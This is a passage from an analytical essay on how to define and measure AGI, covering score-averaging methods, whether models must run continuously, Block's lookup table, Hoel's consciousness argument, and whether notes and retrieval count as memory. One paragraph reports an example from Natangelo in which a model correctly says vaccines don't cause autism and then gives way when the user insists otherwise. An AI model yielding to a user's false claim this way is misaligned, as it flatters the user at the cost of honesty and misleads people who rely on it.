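The tests cover less than their descriptions suggest. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), a companion article by one of the framework's co-authors and a colleague, treats long-term memory storage and continual learning as the same ability. But the test examples mostly involve recalling something or following a rule that the user has stated. None involves getting better at a job through a month of practice, so a system that kept excellent records but never gained a new skill could still score close to 10.

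### Whether strength elsewhere can make up for it

GPT-5's ten scores, as percentages of the marks available, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their arithmetic mean is 57. In an arithmetic mean, a high score in one ability makes up for a low score in another, point for point. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the scores' product, so GPT-5's single zero makes it 0 no matter how well the model does on the other nine abilities.

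Suppose storage improves from 0 to 40 and nothing else changes. The arithmetic mean rises from 57 to 61, and the geometric mean from 0 to about 56. The arithmetic mean seems to rise too little, because gaining the ability to store memories adds the same 4 points as raising auditory processing from 60 to 100. The geometric mean seems too sensitive to the first trace of memory, since a storage score of 1 would already raise it from 0 to about 39.

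The choice of mean affects how close to AGI a system is rated, but not whether it counts as AGI. Both means reach 100 only when all ten scores are 100, so on this definition a system needs lasting storage to qualify, however good it is at mathematics.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the full profile of scores as well as the total. They compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest part, and warn that a system with 90 points and no storage would have a form of amnesia. Khoja and Hiscott still use the total for their forecast. Khoja gives a 50 per cent chance that a company will publicly release a model with a score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. In a later note shared with Khoja and Hiscott's article, Khoja wrote that newer models had increased his confidence. Although the total is an arithmetic mean, a threshold of 95 leaves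 little room for strong abilities to compensate for a weak one. Even with perfect scores on the other nine abilities, a system would need more than half the marks for storage to pass it.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, rejects the arithmetic mean because human abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs durable long-term memory. Fourati's alternative uses a whole family of means, which differ in a number p:

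M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The s's are the ten scores. When p is 1, M(p) is the arithmetic mean. When p is ½, the formula averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result, which gives GPT-5 about 49. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. At −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more, and as p falls towards minus infinity, only the lowest score matters. Fourati averages M(p) over every value of p from −1 to 1. This gives GPT-4 7 per cent and GPT-5 24 per cent, using a slightly higher starting total of 58 for GPT-5.

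Some of these figures depend on how zeros are treated. Fourati replaces each zero with one in a million to keep the calculation from breaking down, which raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 0 to 16. Using one in a billion would give about 8. No experiment supports either number. The overall average depends less on this choice and would drop only from 24 to about 22 if zeros stayed zeros. It is still very sensitive to real improvement in the weakest ability, since raising storage to 40 would bring the average to about 56.

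Fourati also points out that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 18 and 10 per cent. GPT-4's score of 7 is also close to the 6 per cent it got on another difficult reasoning benchmark. These comparisons are weak support, because the percentages measure different things on different scales and a reasoning puzzle doesn't test whether a system remembers anything the next day. When Fourati applied the same formula to seventeen common benchmarks, none of which tests memory across sessions, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67 per cent. Fourati accepts that such a score can't measure progress toward AGI if the benchmarks leave out an essential ability.

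Human cases raise a more serious objection. Imagine a deaf woman who scores zero in auditory processing and a man with a brain injury who scores zero in storage, each with full marks in the other nine abilities. (I ignore the fact that some of the working memory tests also use sound.) Each has an arithmetic mean of 90, a geometric mean of 0 and, if zeros stay zeros, about 36 on Fourati's measure. A score of 0 is an absurd description of the woman's intelligence, since she could run a laboratory. All three measures also give her the same score as the man, who couldn't follow his own experiment from one day to the next.

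An average can't distinguish these two people because it doesn't account for how many other activities depend on the missing ability. Whether other strengths can make up for missing storage therefore depends on the work. Good reasoning may be enough for an hour-long proof, but in a project that takes months it can't recover a result the model no longer has.

### Human abilities as a template for machines

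Hendrycks and colleagues use a theory of human intelligence because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. But language models' abilities don't seem to group the way human abilities do. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac expected to find Cattell-Horn-Carroll factors, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, in models' benchmark scores. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they found a general factor that accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation, and a second that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

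In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found an even larger general factor, which explained 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the usual 40 to 60 per cent for people. Part of the reason is that newer models tend to beat older ones at everything, so their scores rise together whatever the underlying abilities are. Among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, one factor explained 92 per cent of the variation on four benchmarks. The figure was 64 per cent after models trained to reason at length appeared in September 2024, though it was based on only four models.

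These results are a good reason not to assume that a machine's abilities divide into the same ten parts as a person's. But they don't show that machines can do without storage. Factor analysis works only on differences between test-takers, so if every model scores 0 for storage, it can't detect that the ability is missing. The human studies show that people differ in how well they store memories, but that isn't evidence that every general intelligence must store them. That claim needs a separate argument about what storage is for.

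Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* also lists ten faculties, with learning and memory as separate entries, though the team thinks some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines. The team compares a system on each faculty with a sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and regards a score below the median on even one faculty as a significant weakness. It doesn't combine the results into a total, so strength elsewhere can't hide that weakness, and nobody has to decide how much weight to give each faculty.

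Hendrycks and colleagues give every ability the same weight to reward breadth and because they don't know which abilities matter most in AI systems. On-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts how people perform on other tests, but they doubt that the same must hold for machines. Equal weights are reasonable given this uncertainty, but other weights would be too, as they acknowledge. If storage counted for 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5's total would be 44. If storage were left off the list, it would be 63. The weights within each ability are harder to defend. For example, planning and drawing circles quickly with a mouse are worth one point each.

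The geometric mean depends even more on how one divides the list of abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues count storing memories and retrieving them as two abilities, on which GPT-5 scored 0 and 40. Combining them into one ability, long-term memory, with their average score of 20 would leave nine scores with a geometric mean of about 54 instead of 0.

### A score for the model or for the product

The zero also depends on what the testers switch off. A product with a memory feature could save the user's new weight in a file and calculate the body mass index correctly a week later. Hendrycks and colleagues ban external tools from the storage tests and give web search as an example, so it is unclear whether a product's own notes are allowed. Their wider discussion suggests that the zero describes the model without added tools. They regard long contexts and retrieval as workarounds that hide missing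 memory, and propose a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. Khoja and Hiscott likewise attribute the zero to models being "frozen" after training.

The Google DeepMind team would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. Outsiders often can't separate the parts, and testing the model alone wouldn't show how the product performs in use. The team admits that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, as if a calculator made a person more intelligent. Tested this way, a product with good notes could earn storage points for stated preferences, phone numbers and word lists, which fit easily in a text file. Points for faces, voices and films would be harder to earn. Four storage points out of ten would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 0 to about 56, without any change to the model.

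## Whether an intelligent system must keep running between prompts

A language model does nothing between requests, even if the product built on it keeps notes on a disk for the model to use later. Some critics think this inactivity matters more than anything the model forgets. They hold that a mind is a continuing process, and that a system that stops after every answer is only a function, a rule for turning inputs into outputs.

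Both sides of this dispute use the word "persistence", which has at least four meanings. Abilities persist if whatever produces them lasts. A process persists if it keeps running. State persists if information from one occasion affects the next, and the office manager's model lacked this kind of persistence on Tuesday. An individual persists if the one answering today is the same one that answered yesterday.

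A frozen model's abilities last, since its weights could be stored on a disk for ten years and then produce the same probabilities as before. The model runs no process between calls, and it carries state from one session to the next only if the software around it supplies that state. Philosophers disagree about whether a model involves any individual that could persist.

### The argument from idleness

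In *When it Comes to AI*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects that a trained language model has "no spontaneous or ongoing computation" and no model of the world that it can update, and he concludes that it can't be conscious. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) lists "existence before and after interaction" among the things missing from a system that rebuilds its context at every call.

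An argument about intelligence based on these remarks needs three premises: that a language model computes nothing between calls, that a system that computes nothing has no mind, and that intelligence requires a mind.

The premise that a model does no computing between prompts is true of a single conversation, but a popular model's servers are busy day and night with other people's requests. That activity has no effect on the office manager's budget, so it presumably wouldn't satisfy the critics, who want a process that belongs to one agent and continues when nobody is talking to it.

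The link between computing and having a mind is weaker. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that many mental words describe what someone is able or inclined to do rather than an event. He compared this to glass, which can be brittle without ever breaking (quoted in Alston, *Dispositions and Occurrences*, 1971). Ryle also noticed that "know" doesn't work like "run", since nobody knows a fact for two minutes, stops, and starts again after a rest. In another of his examples, a man who is fast asleep still knows French (summarised in EBSCO, *The Concept of Mind by Gilbert Ryle*).

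An engineer under general anaesthetic is a harder case than the sleeper, because no question will wake her. If intelligence were only a disposition to answer when asked, she would lose it during the operation. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* avoids this result by distinguishing dispositions from capacities. A system has a capacity if it would respond given the right internal conditions, such as working muscles or the absence of a paralysing drug. The engineer keeps her capacity to answer throughout, because she would answer if the anaesthetic had worn off and someone asked. By the same reasoning, a model stored on a disk keeps its capacity to answer, because it would answer if a server had loaded it and someone asked.

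A critic can reply that the engineer's brain is still active. Alston's own objection to Ryle supports this reply, since even if a word only describes what someone would do, the state behind it may still involve something going on. Perhaps human knowledge depends on constant brain activity, but that would be a fact about how brains store knowledge, and disks store it differently. Suppose a drug stopped every process in the engineer's brain for an hour, left all the connections intact, and then let everything resume. She would wake up still knowing French and engineering. Although we could reasonably say that she hadn't been thinking during that hour, it would be strange to say that she had never been intelligent.

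Chen and colleagues compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they take to be a system that gives accurate answers only when someone consults it. One commenter at Daily Nous wanted much more argument, and the complaint is partly fair because the comparison assumes that such an oracle would be intelligent. The engineer is better evidence because everyone already agrees that she is intelligent.

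On whether intelligence needs a mind, Newport grants that these fixed networks can encode "an impressive amount of understanding and knowledge", but he objects to calling them conscious.

### The morning reset and the ten-minute timer

A man who woke every morning with his memories exactly as they were on 1 March couldn't manage a project that takes two days. His brain would still run all night, so he would have the continuous process that a language model lacks. During the day he would notice things, daydream and learn, and anyone who met him at noon would think him intelligent.

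Now imagine a harness that calls a frozen model every ten minutes, 144 times a day. Each call begins with a file that the previous call updated. If a call takes thirty seconds, the model computes for 72 minutes a day and is idle for 95 per cent of the time. Even so, it could spend six weeks organising a conference: book the hall, wait for replies, and write again on Thursday to a speaker who hasn't answered. The man could do the same if he kept a good notebook. For long work, then, carrying state forward matters more than running without a break. (Whether such a file is memory is a separate question.)

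| Case | Do abilities last? | Does a process keep running? | Does state carry over? | Is it the same individual? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer under anaesthetic | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Man reset every morning | Yes | Yes | Only within a day | Yes, on most views |
| Model called without notes | Yes | No | Only within a session | Disputed |
| Model called every ten minutes with a file | Yes | No | Yes, through the file | Disputed |

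### What continuous running would add

The timer delays the model's response to events. When something happens at a random moment, the next call comes five minutes later on average, and up to ten minutes later. If an alarm sounds for two minutes, the chance that a call comes during that time is only one in five. The model can read about the alarm in a log afterwards, but by then it may be too late to act, so a system like this couldn't monitor a patient in intensive care, though it could edit a journal.

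Calling the model at shorter intervals reduces the delay before it can respond to an event. Calling it every second takes 86,400 calls a day, which is expensive but doesn't require a different kind of machine. Alternatively, a sensor can trigger a call whenever something happens, but only for the kinds of event someone has set it up to detect.

*Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia et al., 2026) describes a related problem, an "observability gap", in agents that sense their surroundings only while working on a task. Conditions can change between tasks, and the agent finds out when a later task goes wrong. Storing more past information doesn't close the gap, because the agent never observed the change. Running for longer doesn't close it either, because an agent that works for tens of hours on one assignment is still organised around that assignment and stops observing when it is finished.

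Dou and colleagues propose a design, Pera, that adds two components to an ordinary agent. A perception component monitors the results of completed tasks, the agent's stored context and the outside environment. It has to be selective because no agent can process everything there is to monitor. A control component decides whether a change needs action. A single failed action might be an accident, but repeated failures after a website changes its layout suggest that a stored procedure is out of date. If action is needed, the control component creates a "lifecycle task", which maintains something that later tasks depend on. For example, writing a report is an ordinary task, while correcting a preference that should apply to all future reports is a lifecycle task.

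Dou and colleagues use Pera, a conceptual framework, to classify earlier systems and examine one case study in detail. This classification and single case study are weak evidence about how much an agent gains by watching between tasks.

In *Sophia*, Sun, Hong and Zhang (2025) built and ran a prototype agent with an "executive monitor", a small program that is always on. The monitor receives events, ranks them by priority and decides when to call the language model and with what goal. The model's weights stay fixed during the run. The agent stores successful chains of reasoning for reuse and saves its goals, action logs and nightly self-criticism as ordinary files. The researchers gave it five fixed principles and a long-term aim, to grow into a "knowledgeable and trustworthy desk companion".

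Sophia ran for 36 hours in a closed browser environment, where a simulated user's activity appeared in a feed every five virtual minutes. The user was idle between hours 12 and 18, and Sophia carried out 13 tasks it had generated itself, such as studying documentation and reorganising its memory. Its first-attempt success rate on hard tasks (those with more than eight steps) rose from 20 to 60 per cent over the run. When a problem recurred, Sophia needed about 80 per cent fewer reasoning steps than the first time.

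The 13 tasks show that a frozen model can work for hours without a request from a user. It doesn't need to run continuously, since the harness can call it with only its own earlier output as input. Whether those goals were Sophia's own is a question about initiative, since the researchers wrote its aim and principles. The gains in skill are harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues describe the study as small and exploratory, and they leave comparisons with other designs and tests with parts of the system removed for later work. The drop in reasoning steps came from retrieving an earlier solution, which a system that ran only on request could also do. For example, when the simulated user showed signs of stress a second time, Sophia repeated a stored sequence that opened a breathing exercise.

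A process that never stops is useful for work that demands quick reactions and for preparing between requests. Both matter under definitions of AGI that cover nearly everything people do, since nurses, drivers and receptionists have to notice things nobody told them to look for. But frequent calls to the model could meet that need. If a timer triggers calls often enough for the work, the results are the same as those of a process that never pauses, and every digital computer already works in separate steps.

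### Whether the same individual answers each time

A conversation can feel as though it has one partner throughout, even when a provider handles successive messages on different machines. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out several candidates for that partner. One is the model, the abstract function that the architecture and weights define. David Chalmers rejects this candidate partly because the model doesn't change during a conversation, as the partner seems to. Another is a particular piece of hardware running the model, but one chip may process several conversations at once. A single conversation may also pass between a standard model and a reasoning model, which makes it awkward to identify the partner with either. Chalmers prefers to identify the partner with the conversational thread, and accepts that such an individual may be spread over several machines and models.

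Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates. He thinks that successive passes through a model have too little psychological connection for anything to persist across them, and calls the apparent partner a "persisting interlocutor illusion". *Where is the Mind?* replies that more than the transcript's text connects these passes. When a model processes a new token, components called attention heads draw on internal results computed for earlier tokens. This is a good answer to the claim that only text connects the steps, but it is weaker between sessions, when a new context may contain only a few lines of notes.

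For AGI, the important issue is whether an ability depends on one entity being present throughout a task. If Birch is right, thousands of short-lived steps organised the conference with nobody there throughout, but the hall was still booked. A relay of clerks who each worked for ten minutes and left good instructions could also organise a conference, and the lack of a single organiser would not make the result worse.

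Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, lists "Continuity of Identity" among 23 constraints meant to cover only what any general intelligence would need. But Bakshi also calls it an open question whether continuity is a requirement or a feature of human intelligence that stored memory could replicate, which leaves little support for including it in the list.

Natangelo makes a stronger practical case, requiring five things of a lasting conversational partner: memory of when things happened, stable goals, corrections that last, a consistent voice and set of positions, and a stable role. In one of his illustrations, a model correctly states that vaccines don't cause autism, then gives way three turns later when the user insists that they do. The earlier answer was still in the context, so carrying state forward didn't prevent the failure. Someone who relies on a system for months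 has good reason to care whether it keeps its commitments, but testers can check that without deciding whether it is one individual. Natangelo's own comparison also separates performance from identity, since a patient with dissociative identity disorder may do well on tests of separate abilities and still lack a continuous identity.

### The look-up table

Even if idleness doesn't disqualify a model, critics can still object that it is a fixed function. The standard example is a look-up table that produces sensible replies without any intelligence. Block described it in detail in 1981, in his argument against defining intelligence by behaviour.

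Block imagines a machine that holds a conversation lasting at most an hour. People can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers picks out and records every conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and types out its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply. So the capacity to behave intelligently isn't sufficient for intelligence, and how a system produces its behaviour matters too.

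An obvious objection is that Block's lookup table could not exist. On a rough estimate he considers, there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, so a conversation of a hundred such sentences could go in (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that a definition has to hold in every case one can coherently describe, including physically impossible ones. That seems right about definitions, but it doesn't follow that behaviour is poor evidence of intelligence. If no table of this size can exist, anything that converses sensibly on every subject must be doing something else, which may well be intelligence.

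In his reply to Chen and colleagues, Maudlin instead takes language models as proof that an unintelligent system can produce generally good answers without being larger than the universe. But this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. His argument about evidence is better. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance until she learns that someone has been making convincing imitations, and then a glance is no longer enough. Knowing that engineers built a system to produce humanlike text should make people similarly careful about what the text proves. That knowledge gives them a reason to examine the mechanism, but it doesn't determine what they will find.

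Another answer appeals to compression. A model with ten trillion weights contains 10¹³ numbers, so it can't store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations and has to exploit regularities in them. Block considers a similar proposal, based on the work of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, that intelligence means responding sensibly without the explosive growth in resources that the table needs. He objects that anyone who adds this condition concedes that internal processing matters. He also finds the condition ambiguous. If a system must avoid this growth altogether, people may not count as intelligent, since human thinking may only postpone it. If postponing it is enough, some cleverly shortened version of the table may count. Block also describes a computer that needs no table because it predicts a philosopher's typing by calculating the path of every particle in her body, and he thinks it still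 wouldn't be doing philosophy.

That leaves internal processing itself. Block says his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires. This richness may have to do with general principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits he can't define it. He would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. His clearest test is whose intelligence the behaviour reflects. A man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other may play brilliantly, but his play reflects their intelligence rather than his own.

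Some of a language model's output is an echo of this kind, such as a joke copied from its training text, but a correct proof of a previously unproved theorem is not. Block accepts that a machine built with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, even though people designed it. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings to investigate whether its weights contain such methods.

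Block denies intelligence even to a version whose programmers keep adding conversations to the tape forever but never hear the judge's questions. A lookup table that spent the night searching its own entries would be no more intelligent than one that sat idle.

### Hoel's argument about consciousness

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2026) uses a look-up table for another purpose. He starts with how to test a theory of consciousness. The theory predicts from a system's inner workings what, if anything, the system experiences, and an experimenter infers the same thing from its reports and behavior. If the predictions and inferences consistently disagree, the theory is false.

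Replacing the system with one that has different inner workings but identical outputs leaves the experimenter's inference unchanged. If the theory's prediction changes, it no longer matches the inference, and the theory is refuted. If the prediction can never change because the theory considers only outputs, no experiment could count against the theory, and Hoel calls it trivial.

A language model can be replaced using known mathematical results. A network with a single, extremely wide layer can approximate the model's outputs as closely as one likes, and a table can list that network's outputs. If a theory of consciousness counts the table as conscious, it must be based on outputs alone, which makes it trivial. A theory that counts only the model as conscious fails when the table replaces the model. Appealing to compression doesn't help, since a wider or narrower network can give the same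 outputs. Hoel concludes that no informative, testable theory could count a deployed language model as conscious. If an informative, testable theory of consciousness is true, then the model isn't conscious.

Hoel thinks his proof doesn't apply to people because they learn all the time. A person may answer the same question differently tomorrow because of what happened today, and a fixed table can't reproduce that. He thinks in-context learning doesn't exempt a language model, because the record of what has happened is outside the network, in the text that the software feeds back to it. His proof covers the deployed, "dead" network and leaves open what happens during training. He also doesn't think that adding a small module that learns would necessarily make the model conscious of its conversations.

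The proof depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the bare network, the earlier conversation is part of its input. If it is the whole product, including the software that stores the conversation, the same message can get different replies, so the product isn't static by Hoel's definition. He restricts the proof to baseline models, explicitly excluding such additions. Another weak point is the assumption that an experimenter must draw the same inference from a table as from a model. Maudlin would say that knowing an answer came from a table is a good reason to stop trusting it as evidence. Hoel would probably respond that nobody can say which inner workings matter without already having a theory of consciousness.

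Even if the proof succeeds, it doesn't show that frozen models are unintelligent. Every replacement in it keeps the outputs the same, so none of them changes whether a system counts as AGI under a definition based on performance. Someone who agrees with Block that inner workings matter would still have to show that a language model works like the table in the relevant way, which identical outputs can't show. Hoel himself writes of language models lacking consciousness "despite their intelligence".

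He does suggest that models adapt poorly to new situations because they aren't conscious, and aren't conscious because they don't keep learning. This is a conjecture, not part of the proof, and Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results eight months later count against the claim that models adapt poorly. Testers don't need a theory of consciousness to check whether a frozen model can build for months on what it learns, which is a matter of memory and learning.

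## What counts as memory, and whether notes and retrieval qualify

Psychologists use the word "memory" for several abilities, and brain damage can destroy one while leaving the others nearly intact. Whether a saved file counts as a memory therefore depends on which kind of memory the question is about.

### Four kinds of memory

Working memory holds a small amount of information while a person uses it, such as a phone number between reading it and dialling it. Episodic memory is memory of particular events, including where and when they happened. Semantic memory is general knowledge, which people usually keep long after forgetting where they learned it. Psychologists call both episodic and semantic memory explicit memory, because people can consciously recall the contents and state them. Procedural memory is a form of implicit memory that consists of skills, such as riding a bicycle. It builds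 up through practice and appears only in performance.

Engineers have borrowed these terms. *AgentMemBench* (2026) follows the usual practice of treating a model's context as working memory, a record of its past experiences as episodic memory, and facts extracted from that record as semantic memory. The weights resemble both semantic and procedural memory, since training gives a model facts as well as skills.

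| Kind of memory | Example in a person | Nearest equivalent in a language-model system | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Keeping a phone number in mind | The context | A context can hold a whole book word for word |
| Episodic | Recalling Monday's budget meeting | Saved conversations and logs | Software must find the record and put it in the context |
| Semantic | Knowing that Paris is in France | Facts in the weights, distilled notes | The weights take in no new facts during use |
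| Procedural | Riding a bicycle | Skills in the weights | Practice during use doesn't improve them |

A language model that names the capital of France from an empty context has kept that fact in long-term memory since training, perhaps for a year. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report by neuroscientists and engineers, is therefore wrong, taken literally, when it states that language models "do not have long-term memories". But the report is contrasting models with animals, which keep learning over time scales from seconds to a lifetime. A bare model can't add to its long-term memory while it works, and memory features are meant to let it do so.

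### How a note gets back to the model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a guide called *Memory tool* for programmers who want Claude to keep notes in a folder of text files. Switching the feature on adds an instruction to Claude's context to check the folder before doing anything else. In the guide's example, a user asks for help with a customer service ticket. Claude first requests a list of the files in the folder, which are customer service guidelines and refund policies. It then requests the guidelines and uses them in its reply. Claude can also request changes to the files as it works, and those changes carry over to the next session.

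A model can lose information when it writes its notes, because it has to guess what will matter later. Anthropic's message warns Claude that the context might be reset at any moment, and that it could then lose any progress it hasn't recorded. Company policy also limits what gets saved. The consumer version of Claude saves notes by topic during a chat, but its default settings exclude sensitive subjects such as health, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude won't save some information, including financial account numbers, even if the user asks. It might therefore fail Hendrycks and colleagues' storage test, in which a user mentions a new body weight and needs it a week later, because of privacy rules rather than a lack of ability.

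Summarising also loses detail. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, saved short notes, usually after a strong cue such as "remember". OpenAI's *Dreaming* says that these notes went stale, so ChatGPT might still recommend restaurants in Singapore after the user had flown home. The newer system, which OpenAI calls dreaming, runs in the background, combines material from many conversations and revises it as time passes, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one. It still has to leave things out, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the product does not retain every detail. Long sessions can lose detail too, because software can replace a conversation that approaches the context limit with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic advises programmers to use a file to store anything that must be kept.

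The stored information then has to get back into the context. A short profile can go into every conversation, but a large store needs retrieval. A typical retrieval program converts each stored passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same with the new request and adds the closest few passages to the context. If the office manager asks for a hiring plan by quarter, old messages about recruitment may score higher than "financial year begins in April", which mentions neither hiring nor quarters. The plan would then still start in January, even though the correction is stored. ChatGPT searches a user's history only when that seems likely to help.

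Finally, the model has to use what it receives. Language models tend to miss information in the middle of a long context, which *AgentMemBench* cites as a reason longer contexts alone aren't enough. Small losses also add up. If writing, summarising, selecting and using each independently preserved a fact 95 per cent of the time, the fact would survive all four stages only 81 per cent of the time.

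### Testing memory over many sessions

OpenAI has tested the whole process itself. The Decoder reports that on prompts requiring a fact about the user from earlier conversations, ChatGPT's success rate rose from 41.5 per cent in 2024 to 67.9 per cent in 2025 and 82.8 per cent in 2026. Its success rate at following the user's preferences rose from 31.4 to 71.3 per cent. The size of the improvement deserves some caution because OpenAI wrote the tests and sells the product. The remaining failures, about one fact in six and more than one preference in four, are easier to believe because the company had no reason to exaggerate them.

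Researchers commonly use the benchmark LongMemEval. It has 500 questions, according to *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026), and another language model can grade the answers. The questions require a system to extract facts, combine several sessions, reason about dates, notice when information has changed, and decline to answer if the history doesn't contain the answer. Each history is about 115,000 tokens long. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, could already take in 128,000 tokens at once, so a modern model can read the entire history just before answering. LongMemEval then tests careful reading, and a system can do well on it without storing anything. A newer benchmark, BEAM, has histories of up to 10 million tokens, which makes that approach much harder.

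Information that changes is a better test of whether stored notes are useful. Memora, the benchmark in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), requires answers that draw on several sessions and avoid anything a later session has made invalid. It tests language models that read the conversations directly and six systems that store and retrieve memories. All six systems use the same model to write their answers, so differences between their scores come from how they handle memory.

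A system that answers a question correctly may still fail to use that information when it acts. An agent might answer that the financial year begins in April and then build the budget from January. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) introduces a benchmark called MERIT that would catch this mistake, because it scores the final state of a simulated world after the agent has acted. To succeed in its hard tier, the agent must act on the latest value of something that has changed. This is closer to what an employer wants from an assistant's memory, but it still tests memory for facts. A test of procedural memory would have to check whether a month of preparing budgets had made the system better at it.

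### Capability contortions and Otto's notebook

Even if engineers fixed all these leaks, Hendrycks and colleagues would still object to calling the result memory. They call workarounds such as long contexts and retrieval "capability contortions", because they use a system's strengths to cover for a serious weakness. Long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload a model's attention, and don't scale to work that needs weeks of accumulated information. Retrieval, they argue, hides two weaknesses: the model can't reliably recall what is in its own weights, and it has no store of its own experience that it can keep updating. They conclude that searching a database is no substitute for "the holistic, integrated memory required for genuine learning".

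Better engineering could resolve the complaints about cost and scale, which concern present performance. The complaint about concealment is more fundamental, because it implies that even a system with flawless notes would still lack a faculty.

*The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argues that written notes can count as part of a person's memory. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he needs in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook,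 because the entry does for him what Inga's memory does for her. In their view, a process that would count as part of thinking if it happened inside the head should also count when it happens outside.

They don't extend this to every book in the library. Otto's notebook qualifies because he regularly consults it when it is relevant, can get at the information easily, and trusts what he reads without checking it. They also suggest that he must have consciously accepted the information at some point and written it down for that reason, though they are less sure this is essential.

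Anthropic's folder of notes comes close to meeting these conditions. Claude consults it regularly because the harness prompts it to at the start of every task, so Claude doesn't have to remember that the notes exist, as an amnesic person with a diary would. A short file is easy to access, but a search may miss an old passage among millions. Language models also tend to accept what is in their context, sometimes too readily. Past acceptance is the most doubtful condition. The model usually wrote the note itself, but users can edit Claude's saved topics or import notes from another company's product, so a note may record something Claude never encountered. On Clark and Chalmers's criteria, the line about April counts as a memory if the harness loads it every time, but an archive with unreliable search does not.

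Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject the whole argument. In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) and later work, they say its defenders confuse a cause of thinking with a part of it. A pencil helps a mathematician calculate without doing any calculating itself. They also hold that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas the ink in Otto's notebook means something only because people have agreed how to read it. Human memory also has characteristic patterns that a notebook lacks, such as better recall of the beginning and end of a list than of the middle.

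The pencil objection seems unfair to the Otto case, because Clark and Chalmers rely on how the notebook entry guides his action, not just on his holding the notebook. The objection about meaning is stronger, but it is hard to apply to a language model. Otto's brain stores addresses differently from his notebook, whereas a model receives a note from a file as the same kind of tokens as a sentence the user has just typed. Anyone who denies that the note has meaning for the model should therefore say the same about the conversation. Adams and Aizawa might well accept this and deny that a model thinks at all, but that would give no special reason to exclude its notes. Like people recalling lists, models do best with material near the beginning and end of a context. This similarity comes from how the model processes the context, however, and the file itself, like Otto's notebook, preserves an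 entry equally well wherever it appears.

We can apply a performance-based definition of AGI without settling where Otto's mind ends. A system meets the memory requirement if its notes let it do everything that memory lets a person do. Otto's case supports only the idea that notes can replace memory for a fact that fits on one line. He could copy out instructions for playing the violin and still be unable to play.

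### What H.M. lost and what he kept

People who can no longer form new explicit memories provide a more direct test of whether intelligence depends on that ability. The most famous is Henry Molaison, known during his lifetime as H.M. In 1953, when Molaison was 27, the surgeon William Scoville tried to relieve his severe epilepsy by removing tissue from the inner part of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain. The operation removed much of the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new explicit memories, along with most of the amygdala and some neighbouring cortex.

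Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described the results in 1957. H.M.'s IQ was 104 before the operation and 112 nearly two years after it. On a memory scale where 100 is average, he scored 67. He could hold a conversation and keep a number in mind by repeating it, but he forgot them once his attention moved on. Ten months after his family moved to a new house on the same street, he still didn't know the address. His mother had to tell him where the lawn mower was, even if he had used it the day before.

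Yet he could learn new skills. Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand and the paper only in a mirror. His errors fell over three days of practice, though each day he didn't remember having done it before. Decades later, researchers found that he could draw the floor plan of a house he had moved into after the operation, so he hadn't completely lost explicit learning either. He never lived independently. His parents and then a relative looked after him, and he spent his last 28 years in a nursing home.

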